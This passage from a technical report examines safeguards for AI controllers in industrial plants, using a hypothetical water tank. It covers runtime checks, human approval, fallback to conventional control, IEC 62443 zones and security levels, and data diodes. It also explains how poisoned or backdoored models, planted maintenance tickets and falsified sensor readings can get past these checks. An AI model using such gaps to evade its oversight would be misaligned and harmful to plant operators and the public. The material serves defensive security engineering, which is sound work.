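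Simulation and the gates helped most in the tests where the unchecked agent did worst. In one scenario, an unchecked agent lowered the level setpoint of a leaking drum. The drum drained faster, and the plant stopped at 23 minutes, compared with 46 without an agent. The simulation check selected a lower production rate instead, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so differences of one or two stops could be due to chance. The configurations with gates also changed how the agent prepared its proposals, which may explain part of Llama's improvement from 13 stops to 7. All the scenarios involved faults, not an attacker trying to get past the check.

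The simulation check had two advantages it would lack in a real plant. It used an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its current faults, and the plant's clock was paused while the agent and the check worked. In the event-driven test with GPT-5 nano, a decision took an average of 118 seconds with the check and 8 seconds without it. In the fastest scenario, the plant shut down about seven minutes after the fault, so a delay of two minutes could matter.

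### A learned forecast inside the check

Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Agentic Control*, combined a learned forecast with fixed rules. They used recorded tank levels from the SWaT water-treatment plant. When TimesFM, a general forecasting model, predicts that the level will become too high, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite proposes three ways to drain the tank. The check then estimates the effect of each:

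adjusted level at step t = forecast level at step t + μ × min(t + 1, δ)

Here μ is the change in level per step, which is negative for a drain, and δ is the number of steps the drain lasts. The system chooses the proposal with the lowest peak level.

The forecast exceeded the critical level of 1,000 mm in eight of 15 trials, and the chosen action lowered the forecast peak below that level in five of those eight. Of two smaller neural networks, one succeeded in all four trials where it forecast a dangerous level, and the other in two of six. The comparison is weak because both smaller networks forecast a dangerous level in fewer trials. No action was tested on a real tank, and the formula used to choose each action also calculated its result.

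The learned forecast contributes less to safety than it might seem to. Gopali and colleagues report that the language model sometimes proposed adding water to a tank that was already too full. A fixed rule that allows only negative values of μ is enough to block this. Under the formula, any negative μ lowers the whole forecast, so the forecast can never show that a permitted drain would be harmful. The selection rule also has no lower limit on the level and always favours a stronger drain, even one that empties the tank. The 2.0 m limit in the water company's check would prevent that.

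A decision took 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, which is fast enough for most tanks. The forecast is useful for deciding when to act, but the limits should not depend on a learned model, because an attacker could poison the model.

### When the check receives false readings

Gopali and colleagues created their attacks by changing the recorded level that the forecast uses. One type imitated a slowly drifting sensor. In one such trial, the system chose to drain the tank, which the researchers counted as a prevented breach. But if the reading had risen while the actual water level had not, a real tank would have lost water for no reason.

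The main objection to runtime checks is that a check fed by falsified sensor readings approves harmful actions. Suppose false data injection holds the water company's level reading at 3.0 m while the true level is 3.4 m. The AI requests an inflow of 70 cubic metres an hour. The check predicts a level of 3.25 m and releases the command, and every repeated prediction also passes. After 48 minutes, the water reaches the high-level switch, which stops the pump.

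The range and rate limits still apply because they don't use the level reading, but they allow an inflow that slowly overfills the tank. The guarantees of Simplex and TwinGridShield don't help either, because Sha and colleagues assume the controllers can observe the plant's state, and Rafy includes the estimated state among the parts the defender has to trust. In OperAItor, the simulated safety interlocks always received the true state, even when the ordinary controls received a false reading, but a real plant can only approximate this.

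The check therefore needs an independent level sensor, just as the AI controller does. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) adds that using different algorithms can reduce shared failures.

The company could also limit how much water the tank may gain between independent measurements of its level. The check would add up the difference between inflow and outflow, using flow meters that the attacker doesn't control, and require a hand measurement once the total reached 10 cubic metres. The slow drift attack described earlier added 1.2 cubic metres an hour, so the check would require a measurement after 8 hours and 20 minutes, when the level was 3.5 m. Ordinary meter error could bring the total to 10 cubic metres just as quickly, so staff might have to measure the tank about three times a day.

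The objection is strongest when the AI and the check share a sensor. Poisoned training data and false maintenance tickets change what the AI proposes, but they needn't change the readings the check receives. If those readings are unaffected, a simple check can stop many harmful commands, but it can't stop harm that its limits don't cover. The poisoned robot arms, for example, dropped parts while moving at permitted speeds.

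### Human approval and its time limits

When a check can't settle a case, it can pass the case to a person, but the plant may change while that person decides. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the execution gap. In the paper's example, a language model proposes restarting a conveyor. While the proposal waits for approval, another operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The restart command is still valid in form, but carrying it out could now injure someone.

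Checking the command again just before release shortens the unprotected interval but doesn't eliminate it. In tests with software controllers, D'Agati and colleagues found that any check that used a copy of the plant's state left such an interval. The check could miss a pause that arrived between a few milliseconds and just over 100 milliseconds after the command. Only a check inside the controller that owned the state eliminated the interval.

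Another test used commands that carry a version number for the state they rely on. The controller refuses a command if the number has since changed, even if an operator paused and then resumed the line. The version number should cover only the relevant parts of the state. When a single number covered the whole system, unrelated updates could cause the controller to reject every valid command.

The tank needs the same protection over longer periods. Suppose the AI proposes an inflow of 70 cubic metres an hour while customers are drawing 60, but they are drawing only 30 by the time an operator approves it. The level would then rise by 2 m an hour and reach the switch in 24 minutes. Each approval should therefore expire after a few minutes, and the check should repeat its prediction before releasing the command.

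The time available for approval is:

time for approval = time until harm − time the response needs to work

If inflow exceeds outflow by 20 cubic metres an hour from a level of 3.0 m, the water reaches the switch in 48 minutes. Stopping the inflow takes four minutes, so the operator has 44 minutes to decide. At 3.7 m, the operator has only two. Operators of power grids may have just seconds, so grids need automatic responses that engineers have approved in advance.

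CISA and its partners cite safety and latency as reasons to limit AI control without a human in the loop. For AI that only makes recommendations, they suggest sending the recommendations through the plant's existing change-management process. They also recommend logging the AI's decisions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines, which helps investigators tell whether a person or the AI made a change.

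If nobody responds in time, the check should block any new action that increases the risk. Blocking an action that reduces the risk, such as slowing the pump when the tank is nearly full, would be dangerous, so the company should let the PLC take such actions without approval.

Approval also works poorly when there are too many requests. An attacker who can make the AI produce many doubtful proposals could overwhelm the operator, who may start approving them without looking closely. The check can reject clear violations automatically and send only the uncertain cases to the operator. For those cases, the operator's screen should show the predicted level and an independent reading, because operators often over-rely on a system's advice even when they check it.

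### Falling back to conventional or manual control

CISA and its partners recommend that every AI-enabled process have a way to revert to traditional automation or manual control. They advise owners to negotiate with suppliers over when AI features can be switched off, and to keep the operator in control of switching them off. They also want plants to include AI failures in their safety and incident-response procedures, with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI.

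The right fallback depends on what has failed. The table gives possible rules for the tank, assuming the company has installed a second level sensor.

| Event | Fallback | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The AI server sends no command for five minutes | The PLC controls the level | The sensors still agree |
| The check blocks three commands in an hour | The PLC controls the level, and staff investigate | The AI may be faulty or under attack |
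| The check itself fails | The PLC controls the level and rejects all AI commands | Nothing can test the AI's proposals |
| The level sensors differ by 0.1 m | An operator controls the pump using hand measurements | The PLC might follow a false reading |

Fallback also gives attackers a new target, because anyone who can make the check block three commands can force the plant out of AI control whenever they like. This causes little harm if the conventional controller works almost as well, but it could be costly in a plant that relies on AI for much of its efficiency. Staff need regular practice at running the plant without AI.

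Returning to AI control should take longer than leaving it. When Sha and colleagues replace a controller, the new one first receives live readings and calculates commands that the plant doesn't use. The system switches over once those commands settle, and it can return to the old controller if the switch fails. After an incident, the water company could run its AI in this way and compare the AI's proposals with the PLC's commands. A successful comparison wouldn't rule out a backdoor whose trigger hadn't appeared, so the company should also find the cause of the incident and restore the model from a version that predates it before reconnecting the AI.

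## Where to place the AI in the network: zones and conduits

A runtime check can stop a harmful command only if the AI has no other route to the equipment. On an undivided network, the server that runs the water company's AI controller could reach the PLC, the operators' screen and the historian, so an intruder on the server could bypass the check and write to the PLC. To prevent this, the company can divide its equipment into zones and control the conduits that connect them.

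### The procedure in IEC 62443-3-2

IEC 62443 is the main international series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. Part 3-2, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), sets out how to divide a system into zones and conduits and how to decide what protection each one needs. It specifies the steps but leaves the design to the company. The introduction to the US edition (ISA, 2020) states that no simple recipe exists because plants face different threats and companies tolerate different amounts of risk.

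| Step | What the company does | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the system | Draws a boundary around it and lists every way in | The PLC, sensors, pump, SCADA, historian and AI server, with links to the office and the AI's supplier |
| 2. Assess the initial risk | Estimates the worst an attack could do without countermeasures | The tank overflows, or customers lose their water |
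| 3. Partition | Groups the equipment into zones and the communication channels into conduits | The AI server gets its own zone |
| 4. Assess each zone and conduit in detail | Identifies threats, weaknesses, consequences and likelihoods | A supplier's altered update takes over the AI |
| 5. Set targets | Gives each zone and conduit a target security level from 1 to 4 | The conduit into the control zone gets a higher target than the one out of it |
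| 6. Document | Records the requirements and the assumptions behind them | "The AI may send only an inflow setpoint" |
| 7. Approve | Has the managers accountable for the process review the results | The head of water supply accepts the remaining risk |

After partitioning, the company compares the initial risk with the risk it can tolerate. It needs the detailed assessment only if the initial risk is higher.

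The standard requires companies to separate control equipment from business systems. They must also separate safety equipment from everything else or treat the combined zone as safety-related. The standard recommends separate zones for wireless devices, temporarily connected devices and devices that connect through outside networks. An AI that depends on a supplier's cloud falls into the last group. The company has to choose the zone for an on-site AI server based on its own risk assessment.

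The detailed assessment compares the risk before and after countermeasures. Suppose the company accepts one loss of supply from an attack every 100 years. It guesses that someone will take over the AI server once every 20 years and could then always empty the tank, which is five times the accepted rate. If a runtime check would stop nine out of ten such attempts, the expected rate falls to once every 200 years, which is acceptable. These inputs are guesses because there are no records of such attacks from which to estimate their frequency. Many companies use ratings such as low, medium and high instead of numerical rates.

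### A zone plan for the tank

The company could divide its equipment into four zones:

- **Control zone:** the PLC, level sensor, flow meters, inlet pump, SCADA server, operators' screen and runtime check.
- **Safety zone:** the high-level switch and its wiring to the pump.
- **Historian zone:** the historian.
- **AI zone:** the server that runs the AI controller and the computer that retrains it.

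Under ISA's definition, a conduit can connect more than two zones, so one conduit can carry readings to both the historian and the AI. A second, much narrower conduit carries setpoints back.

| Conduit | Direction | What it permits | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | From the control zone to the historian and AI zones, and from the historian to the AI | Level, inflow, outflow and pump speed once a minute; past records for forecasts and retraining | Any message into the control zone, and any change to the historian by the AI |
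| Setpoints | From the AI zone to the control zone | One number, an inflow from 0 to 90 m³ an hour, at most every five minutes | Changes to the PLC's program, limits or other settings, and any connection to the operators' screen |

A gateway at the control-zone end of the setpoint conduit inspects each message and passes valid ones to the runtime check. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance from the UK National Cyber Security Centre and seven partner agencies, recommends a "known good" approach, in which the gateway accepts only messages with the expected structure and values. The gateway should also decode any encoded field and inspect the contents, because checking only the field's length or format could miss a bad value inside.

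The safety zone has no data connection. If operators want to see the switch's status on their screen, the company could add a link that only carries data out of the zone. OT Security Notes' *Data Diodes* (2026) shows such a link in its example of a zoned plant.

New models and software updates also need a way into the AI zone. Staff could bring them in on removable drives, but CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) describes such drives as a significant route for attacks on isolated systems. It recommends strictly controlling who may use the drives and verifying digital signatures before anyone opens the files.

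*Security Aspects of Zones and Conduits in IEC 62443* (2026) argues that conduits in particular need more detailed design principles, and proposes some, along with a flow chart for connecting zones with different security levels. These principles matter for the tank because the AI zone takes in data and software from several sources, so the company may trust it less than the control zone, yet the AI's output goes straight to the controller.

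### Four places for the AI

A zone is a logical group, so the company can give the AI server its own zone without moving it to another room. It could also run the AI in a buffer network or in the supplier's cloud. A buffer network, often called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), is a separate segment between the plant and the office, so that neither has to connect directly to the other. The delays in the table are approximate and vary with the equipment.

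| Placement | Typical delay | Exposure | What a compromised AI could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the control zone | Milliseconds | Intruders who are already in the control zone | The PLC, SCADA server and operators' screen |
| Own zone at site level | Milliseconds to tens of milliseconds | Users and software with access to site systems such as the historian | Data it may read, and the PLC through the setpoint conduit |
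| Buffer network | Seconds to minutes if it uses copied data | The office network and remote users | Copies of plant data and neighbouring servers, but the PLC only if the company adds a conduit back |
| Supplier's cloud | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds, plus outages | The internet, the supplier's staff and its own suppliers | Data from many customers, and the equipment of every customer that accepts its commands |

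Delay hardly matters for the tank. Even at the worst-case rise of 4.5 m an hour, data a minute old would be wrong by only 7.5 cm. Other processes allow much less delay. The Texas A&M test rig has a control cycle of 100 milliseconds, which a single exchange with a distant cloud could use up. CISA and its partners say timing requirements vary greatly between sectors and matter more when the AI takes an active part in control.

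A lost connection is a bigger problem for the tank than a slow one. If the PLC takes over after five minutes without a command, the water could rise by 37.5 cm in that time and by another 30 cm while the PLC stops the inflow. Starting from the normal 3.0 m, the level would peak just below 3.7 m, too low to trip the high-level switch. If the level was already 3.2 m when the connection failed, the switch would have to stop the pump.

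The cloud also exposes data for longer. CISA and its partners note that pressures, flows and temperatures are normally useful to an outsider only briefly, but a model trained on them may retain them in statistical form. A foreign supplier may also have to obey its own government's orders. The agencies suggest asking suppliers whether their AI can run on site or without a continuous internet connection. If the AI needs a new connection, such as remote access, they want that connection to pass through the plant's existing buffer network or a jump host, a secured computer that outside users must log in to first.

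A separate zone at site level is the best trade-off for the AI controller. It adds almost no delay and leaves a compromised server with only one narrow route to the PLC. The language-model adviser belongs in the buffer network, since it reads tickets and suppliers' notices from outside and doesn't send commands.

### One-way gateways

A firewall uses rules to decide which messages may pass, so a mistake in the rules can let through messages that should be blocked. A data diode can physically carry data in only one direction. In a common design, one side has a light source and the other has a light detector, with nothing to carry a signal back. According to the NCSC, configuration errors therefore can't restore two-way communication.

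In the typical historian export that OT Security Notes describes, the sending side of the diode reads the plant's historian and transmits the data, and the receiving side writes it to a second historian in the buffer network or the office. Business software reads only this copy. An AI that uses the copy can make forecasts and recommendations, but an attacker who takes over the AI cannot reach the plant through the diode.

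The one-way design makes data delivery less reliable. Networks normally use a back channel to ensure that data arrives (techUK, 2024). Without one, the sender can't learn that a record was lost. Engineers can number the records so that the receiver can detect gaps, and send each record twice. If one transmission in 1,000 fails at random, a plant that sends one record a minute loses about 1.4 a day. Sending each record twice reduces this to about one every two years, although a fault that lasts several seconds could destroy both copies if they are sent close together.

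A diode also does not check the data. A falsified level reading passes through it to the historian copy, and from there into the AI's forecasts and training data.

CISA and its partners advise pushing data out to the AI. A company can do this with a diode or with ordinary software, but only the diode stops data from coming back. NCSC recommends that all connections start from inside the plant, so that no port is left open for outsiders to attack. However, an ordinary connection started this way still carries replies. For example, the tank's gateway could contact the AI server every five minutes and ask for the latest setpoint. This would follow NCSC's recommendation, but the AI's reply would still control the pump.

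A true one-way link prevents the AI from controlling the pump directly, because no command can travel back to it. The AI can only advise, and a person has to enter its recommendation on the plant side. That person may still accept bad advice, so the AI can influence the pump even though the diode blocks the network path.

A second diode for the return path would restore control, but also much of the risk. NCSC advises against pairing two diodes in opposite directions and relying on software on the trusted side to process what comes in, because that software would again handle untrusted data. It also says that monitoring, analytics and business systems should observe the plant but have no direct control over it. A company that wants its AI to send commands should therefore protect the AI as part of the control system rather than as an analytics tool.

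### Whether following the standard is enough

Scott Reynolds, a past president of ISA, told Food Engineering that plants following the ISA/IEC 62443 series should have little risk from embedded AI, meaning AI that suppliers build into control products. He argues that zones and conduits allow only communication that the company has explicitly approved, so the network will block the AI from communicating outside its zone without that approval.

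A network that blocks everything by default stops hidden connections, even if nobody at the plant knows about them. CISA and its partners warn that some OT devices now have built-in AI that may need the internet to work, and that suppliers may not tell customers about functions that make outside connections.

But an attacker may not need a forbidden connection. *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*, a Eurasia Review opinion article on OT security in general, points out that an engineering workstation must sometimes program a controller. An attacker who takes over the workstation gains a route the plant created for maintenance, and a correctly working firewall will let the attacker's commands through.

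A message on either of the tank's conduits can be valid but carry a false or harmful value. A level reading of 2.5 m is valid on the readings conduit even if the true level is 3.0 m. On the setpoint conduit, suppose customers are drawing 60 cubic metres an hour and the AI sends an inflow setpoint of 70. The message has the right form, comes from the right server and is within the permitted range, but the level rises by 0.5 m an hour and reaches the switch after 96 minutes. With a setpoint of 50, the tank runs empty in six hours, and no switch prevents it. The gateway passes either setpoint, so only a runtime check with an accurate level reading can stop the harm.

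In Reynolds's defense, following the series involves more than setting up zones. The detailed risk assessment should identify a harmful setpoint as a threat, and the company should then add a countermeasure such as the runtime check. But the protection then comes from the added check, and a company will add it only if its assessors think of the threat. Assessors who have dealt only with conventional controllers can easily miss poisoned historian data and planted maintenance tickets.

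An IBM survey that Food Engineering cites also partly supports Reynolds. Of the organisations in the survey, 13% had suffered breaches involving their AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. It is impossible to tell how much such controls would have helped without knowing how many of the other organisations also lacked them. The most common incidents came through the AI supply chain, in compromised applications, plug-ins and software interfaces, and a company may have approved those connections. All the breaches were in business networks, so they are weak evidence of how often attackers reach AI in control systems.

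The table shows what the zone plan does against different attacks on the tank, assuming that the company has configured it correctly.

| Attack | Effect of segmentation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in AI contacts its supplier without approval | Stops it | No conduit permits the connection |
| An office intruder connects directly to the PLC | Stops it | The office has no conduit to the control zone |
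| An intruder on the AI server tries to reprogram the PLC | Stops it | The gateway accepts only an inflow setpoint |
| Ransomware infects the historian | Limits it | The PLC keeps working, but the company may lose its records |
| An intruder edits the historian to poison the model | Limits it | Fewer people can reach the historian, but the edited data then travels on an approved conduit |
| A supplier delivers an altered model | Limits it | The model can change only the inflow |
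| Someone falsifies the level at the sensor | No effect | The false reading looks like any other |
| A contractor plants false information in a ticket | No effect | The adviser's job is to read tickets |
| A compromised AI sends a harmful setpoint within its range | No effect | The conduit exists to carry setpoints |

Attackers can sometimes still carry out the attacks marked as stopped by finding a configuration mistake or a machine with more access than it needs, like the SCADA gateway in Booz Allen's laboratory test. The water company's gateway is also a valuable target, so the company has to keep the gateway's software up to date and restrict who can change its rules.

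Zones also help after an attack. NCSC distinguishes between cutting off a whole site, cutting off one affected service, and cutting off a site while leaving trusted one-way links in place. A plant with an undivided network generally has only the first option. The water company could close the setpoint conduit and let the PLC run the tank, while the historian kept receiving readings for investigators to examine. If the readings were in doubt, staff would have to switch to manual control.

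### What zero trust changes

In a traditional network, a user or device that gets past the outer defences can often move freely inside. A zero-trust network is designed on the assumption that an attacker may already be inside, so it checks every request for access, wherever it comes from.

In April 2026, CISA and four other US government bodies published advice on adapting this approach to OT. They write that segmentation alone "is not foolproof". Someone can bridge an air gap (a physical separation between networks), misconfigure a virtual network or set access rules that are too generous. The agencies therefore recommend continuously verifying that the divisions work. They also recommend dividing the network more finely, for example by separating control systems from safety systems and setting read and write permissions for each data point in a PLC.

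For the tank, the PLC could limit the AI server's account to reading four values and writing one. An intruder who got past the gateway from the AI server would face this second barrier. CISA also advises against direct trust between the office and plant login systems, so staff shouldn't be able to log in to the AI server with their office accounts.

Many older PLCs can't check accounts or permissions, and CISA considers it neither reasonable nor feasible to apply every office security measure to OT. A newer device in front of such a PLC has to do the checking instead. Operators also need a documented way to get emergency access, because a failed login must not prevent them from making the process safe.

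The US National Security Agency (NSA) followed on 8 October with *Hardening Department of War Critical Operational Technology Environments with Zero Trust Principles*. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* reports that the guidance is mainly for owners and operators of defence and national security networks, but that the NSA also recommends it to those who protect other critical infrastructure. The announcement set no deadline. According to ExecutiveGov, the NSA warns that adding AI to OT creates new attack surfaces and opportunities for disruption.

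ExecutiveGov's *Coast Guard Task Force Takes On Zero Trust at Scale* reports that the guide lists 84 activities, including 26 high-impact steps that organisations can take now. The Pentagon's earlier OT guidance sets 84 of its 105 activities as the minimum, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Issues Zero Trust OT Guidance*, so the two lists of 84 may be the same. NIST's draft revision of its OT guide also includes zero trust. NIST released the draft on 21 September and accepted comments until 30 November, according to Eurasia Review.

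Zero trust makes it harder to impersonate the AI server or use it to reach other equipment. It helps much less when the server is genuine but its model is poisoned. The PLC can confirm which machine sent a request for 50 cubic metres an hour, but that doesn't show whether the flow rate is safe.

### Connected devices and cloud services

Zone plans are harder to draw when one device does several jobs or part of the control system runs elsewhere. IEC PAS 62443-1-6, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025), addresses this problem for the industrial internet of things, meaning industrial equipment with widespread network connections. This publicly available specification, an interim document that expires after four years, explains how to apply the existing 62443 series and identifies gaps for later revisions to fill. It covers connected equipment in general, but much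 of its advice applies to AI that suppliers build into devices or run in the cloud.

According to IEC, the creators of the Purdue model never intended it as a security model. A single connected device may now work at several Purdue levels. For example, some PLC modules can send data directly to business databases, which opens paths that didn't exist when all data passed through the historian. IEC suggests that a device with several functions may need its own zone, and that companies should consider protecting each function as well as each physical device.

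A company that uses a cloud service should secure the connection and also confirm that the service is authentic and performs as expected, both at the start and during operation. IEC gives the example of a company that sets requirements for properties such as availability and integrity, then checks both the cloud and the communication channels against them. The closer a service is to controlling the process, the more checking the company may want. The company remains responsible for deciding how much risk to accept, even when a supplier runs the service.

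For the tank's AI, those checks could include comparing the cloud's setpoints with those from a copy of the model kept on site. Agreement would show that the cloud was running the expected model, but a poisoned model would pass because both copies would have the same fault. IEC says that the IEC 62443 series doesn't yet cover zero trust or this continuing verification, so the company would have to write its own requirements into the supplier's contract.

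Built-in AI creates another difficulty for Reynolds's argument. If the water company replaces its PLC with one that contains the AI controller, setpoints pass between the AI and the pump's control program without crossing the network. A firewall can still stop the device from contacting its supplier, but it cannot inspect the setpoints because no conduit carries them. The company would need the manufacturer to separate the two functions inside the device and put a runtime check between them, or it could keep the AI on a separate server.

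## What security levels require of an AI component

After drawing its zones and conduits, the water company sets a target security level (SL) for each. The levels run from 1 to 4, and each assumes a stronger attacker than the one before. The table gives the newest wording, from *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft from CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body. The draft would amend part 4-2 of IEC 62443, which covers components such as PLCs, servers and software.

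| Level | Misuse | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or accidental | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| SL 2 | Deliberate | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| SL 3 | Deliberate | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| SL 4 | Deliberate | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

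Level 0 has no requirements. Levels 3 and 4 cover attackers with the same means and skills, who differ only in resources and motivation.

Security levels used to be called "security assurance levels", the term Gilsinn and Schierholz used in *Security Assurance Levels* and which still appears in Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017) quotes the older definition, which the name suited because it made a level a measure of confidence that the system has no vulnerabilities and works as intended. CENELEC's draft defines a level as a set of security measures that supports a degree of risk reduction. This is a weaker guarantee, but an AI supplier can more easily meet it, because nobody can show that a large neural network works as intended for every possible input.

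### Target, capability and achieved levels

Dragos' *Understanding ISA/IEC 62443* distinguishes three kinds of security level. The target level (SL-T) is what the company decides a zone or conduit needs. The capability level (SL-C) is what a product can provide by itself if configured properly. The achieved level (SL-A) is what the installed system provides.

An AI server's target, capability and achieved security levels can all differ. Under CENELEC's draft, a component at level 1 must identify its human users but may let several people share an account. Level 2 requires a separate identity for each person, and level 3 adds a second factor, such as a one-time password. Suppose a company sets a target of 3 and buys a server with a capability of 2. It can close the gap by requiring everyone to log in through a jump host that enforces a second factor. If staff later start sharing one account,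 the achieved level falls to 1, although the server's capability is still 2.

Dragos calls an addition like the jump host a compensating countermeasure. Huehn's *Terminology in IEC 62443* describes these countermeasures as a bridge between a zone's target security level and a component's capability. CENELEC's draft renames them "supporting measures" and requires suppliers to document any that a component needs. An AI component needs many of them because a learned model has almost no security functions of its own, so the surrounding software and network have to provide those functions.

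### Seven numbers for the tank's AI

IEC 62443 groups its requirements under seven foundational requirements and gives each group its own security level, because a zone may need strong protection of one kind and little of another. A zone's level is therefore a vector of seven numbers. Gilsinn and Schierholz contrast this with safety integrity levels, which describe a safety function with a single number.

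The table gives possible targets for the water company's AI zone. As an adviser, the AI shows the operator a recommended inflow. As a controller, it sends the inflow setpoint to the control zone without approval. The numbers are a judgement about this imaginary tank and don't come from the standard.

| Foundational requirement | Adviser | Controller | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identification and authentication control: who is connecting? | 2 | 3 | A stolen password could give an intruder control of the pump, so the controller needs a second factor |
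| 2. Use control: what may they do? | 2 | 3 | Only the controller has permission to change a setpoint |
| 3. System integrity: has anyone altered the software or data? | 3 | 3 | An altered model is dangerous in both roles |
| 4. Data confidentiality: who can read the data? | 2 | 2 | Past readings help an attacker in both roles |
| 5. Restricted data flow: what may cross the zone's boundary? | 2 | 3 | The company must be able to cut off the controller quickly |
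| 6. Timely response to events: will staff find out about an attack? | 2 | 3 | No operator reviews the controller's setpoints |
| 7. Resource availability: does the system keep working? | 1 | 2 | Operators can manage without advice, but losing the controller disturbs the process |

Written as vectors, the targets are:

SL-T(adviser) = (2, 2, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1)

SL-T(controller) = (3, 3, 3, 2, 3, 3, 2)

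The adviser needs as much integrity as the controller. In the experiment on automated fault diagnosis, people accepted a wrong diagnosis about as often from an aid that only advised as from one that made repairs after confirmation. Removing the AI's authority to act therefore does little to reduce the harm from an altered model, unless operators check its advice against independent evidence.

The vector also shows what a product lacks. If the company buys a server with a capability of 2 in all seven groups, the shortfalls are:

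adviser: (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0)

controller: (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0)

The same server needs extra measures in one group when it only advises, but in five when it acts as a controller. A company should therefore repeat this comparison before it lets an advisory server act on its own.

### What the requirements ask of a learned model

IEC 62443-3-3 sets the security requirements for whole control systems, and IEC 62443-4-2 sets those for components. Each requirement has a basic version, and many have enhancements that apply at higher security levels. Five of these requirements matter most for AI components.

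Input validation requires a component to check the data it receives from outside. CENELEC explains that this is meant to prevent misinterpretation, for example when a component mistakes data for instructions, which closely resembles prompt injection. The usual checks cover the format, length and meaning of the data. Ordinary software around the tank's controller can easily do this by rejecting a missing reading or a level of 9 m, but it will accept a false level that is plausible.

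This requirement is harder for a language-model adviser to meet, because it can't reliably keep instructions and data apart. A filter can reject a ticket that is too long or in the wrong format, but not a well-written ticket with a false claim about the level sensor. A higher target level doesn't help either, because the draft's acceptance test is the same at all four levels and requires only that the component withstand invalid input.

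The deterministic output requirement applies to components connected to the process. If an attack prevents normal operation, the component must put its outputs into a predetermined state. CENELEC lists three options: remove power, hold the last good value, or switch to a fixed value. The requirement does not exclude models that can give different answers to the same question.

None of these keeps the tank safe for long. Suppose customers are drawing 60 cubic metres an hour and the level is 3.0 m. If the pump loses power, the tank runs empty in an hour. If the AI server holds an inflow of 90 cubic metres an hour, the water reaches the high-level switch in 32 minutes. A fixed inflow of 60 cubic metres an hour keeps the level steady only until demand changes. The PLC therefore has to take over soon afterwards.

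Simple software on the AI server can meet this requirement, whatever model the server runs. However, a poisoned model sends its setpoints on time and in the right format, so the server gets no sign that normal operation has ended and the software should act. This requirement is also the same at every security level.

The requirement for software and information integrity suits AI much better, because a model's weights are stored in a file like any other. At level 1, a component must check its stored software, configuration and other information for changes, and record and report the results. Level 2 adds proof of origin, such as a digital signature. Level 3 adds an automatic alert when someone attempts an unauthorised change. The company can apply the same checks to the historian records it uses for training. CENELEC recommends that suppliers list any information they leave unchecked and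 justify the omission, so an assessor can ask about any training data left unchecked. But the checks only detect changes, so they will pass a poisoned model that the company itself signed.

The gateway has to protect the zone boundary, since the model can't contribute to this. From level 2 upwards, part 3-3 requires the boundary to block everything that isn't explicitly permitted. From level 3, the company must also be able to cut all traffic, and the boundary must block traffic if its own protection fails. This is why the controller has a target of 3 for restricted data flow. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) adds that a level is only a target and doesn't determine which rule to use. The engineer who sets up the gateway can't work out from a target of 3 that the gateway should accept only inflows from 0 to 90 cubic metres an hour.

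CENELEC's draft requires a component with a human user interface to be able to show whether a particular person took an action. It extends this requirement to actions by software and devices only at level 4. The tank's controller, with a use-control target of 3, could therefore meet its target even if nobody could prove that the AI had sent a particular setpoint. CISA and its partners recommend giving the AI a distinct identity, which would make such proof possible. They also want audit logs to include timestamps, inputs and outputs.

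Storage is no obstacle, because one setpoint every five minutes makes only 288 a day. If the company also keeps every version of the model, engineers can feed the recorded inputs back into the right version and check whether it produces the same setpoint. They may still not know why the model produced that setpoint, which CISA and its partners warn can complicate regulatory audits. The logs also need protection, which the draft requires from level 2 up. Level 4 adds hardware-enforced write-once storage.

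### What has no counterpart in IEC 62443

CENELEC's draft defines dozens of terms and abbreviations, but none for AI or machine learning. IEC 62443 does not require that training data be accurate, that a model withstand inputs designed to cause errors, or that it still behave acceptably after retraining.

*Can AI Be Trusted in Industrial Automation?* (Thermos, 2026) is the closest thing to a published mapping of the standard to AI components. It applies the standard's main concepts, such as zones, security levels and secure development, to data pipelines, model stores and operators' screens, but it doesn't go through the individual requirements. The next table maps these for the three gaps. It is an unofficial interpretation, and the tests in the last column are suggestions.

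| Gap | Closest requirement | What could still happen | A test that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data integrity | Software and information integrity | The model learns from readings that were false from the start | Compare a sample of the records with independent measurements before training |
| Resistance to crafted inputs | Input validation | A small change in a valid reading causes a large change in the setpoint | Shift the readings slightly and limit how far the setpoint may move |
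| Behaviour after retraining | Support for updates | The company installs a correctly signed model that lets the tank run low | Run the new and original models on the same set of scenarios |

For the second test, the company might require that an error of 0.1 m in the level reading never change the setpoint by more than 5 cubic metres an hour. That would make the water rise or fall by at most an extra 0.25 m an hour. Engineers can test the whole range of a single reading, but with 100 readings, even shifting each one up or down gives 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to test. A future standard could instead make the test harder at each level. Level 2 might use random changes, level 3 an attacker who has trained an imitation of the model, and level 4 an attacker with complete knowledge of it.

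The standard's update requirements are also poorly suited to retraining. From level 2, a component must verify the origin and integrity of an update before installing it. A conventional patch usually changes a known part of a program, so engineers know where to look for side effects. Belliardi points out that a model may instead need retraining on a new dataset. Retraining can change the model's behaviour in situations unrelated to the original fault, and a valid signature doesn't show whether the change is safe.

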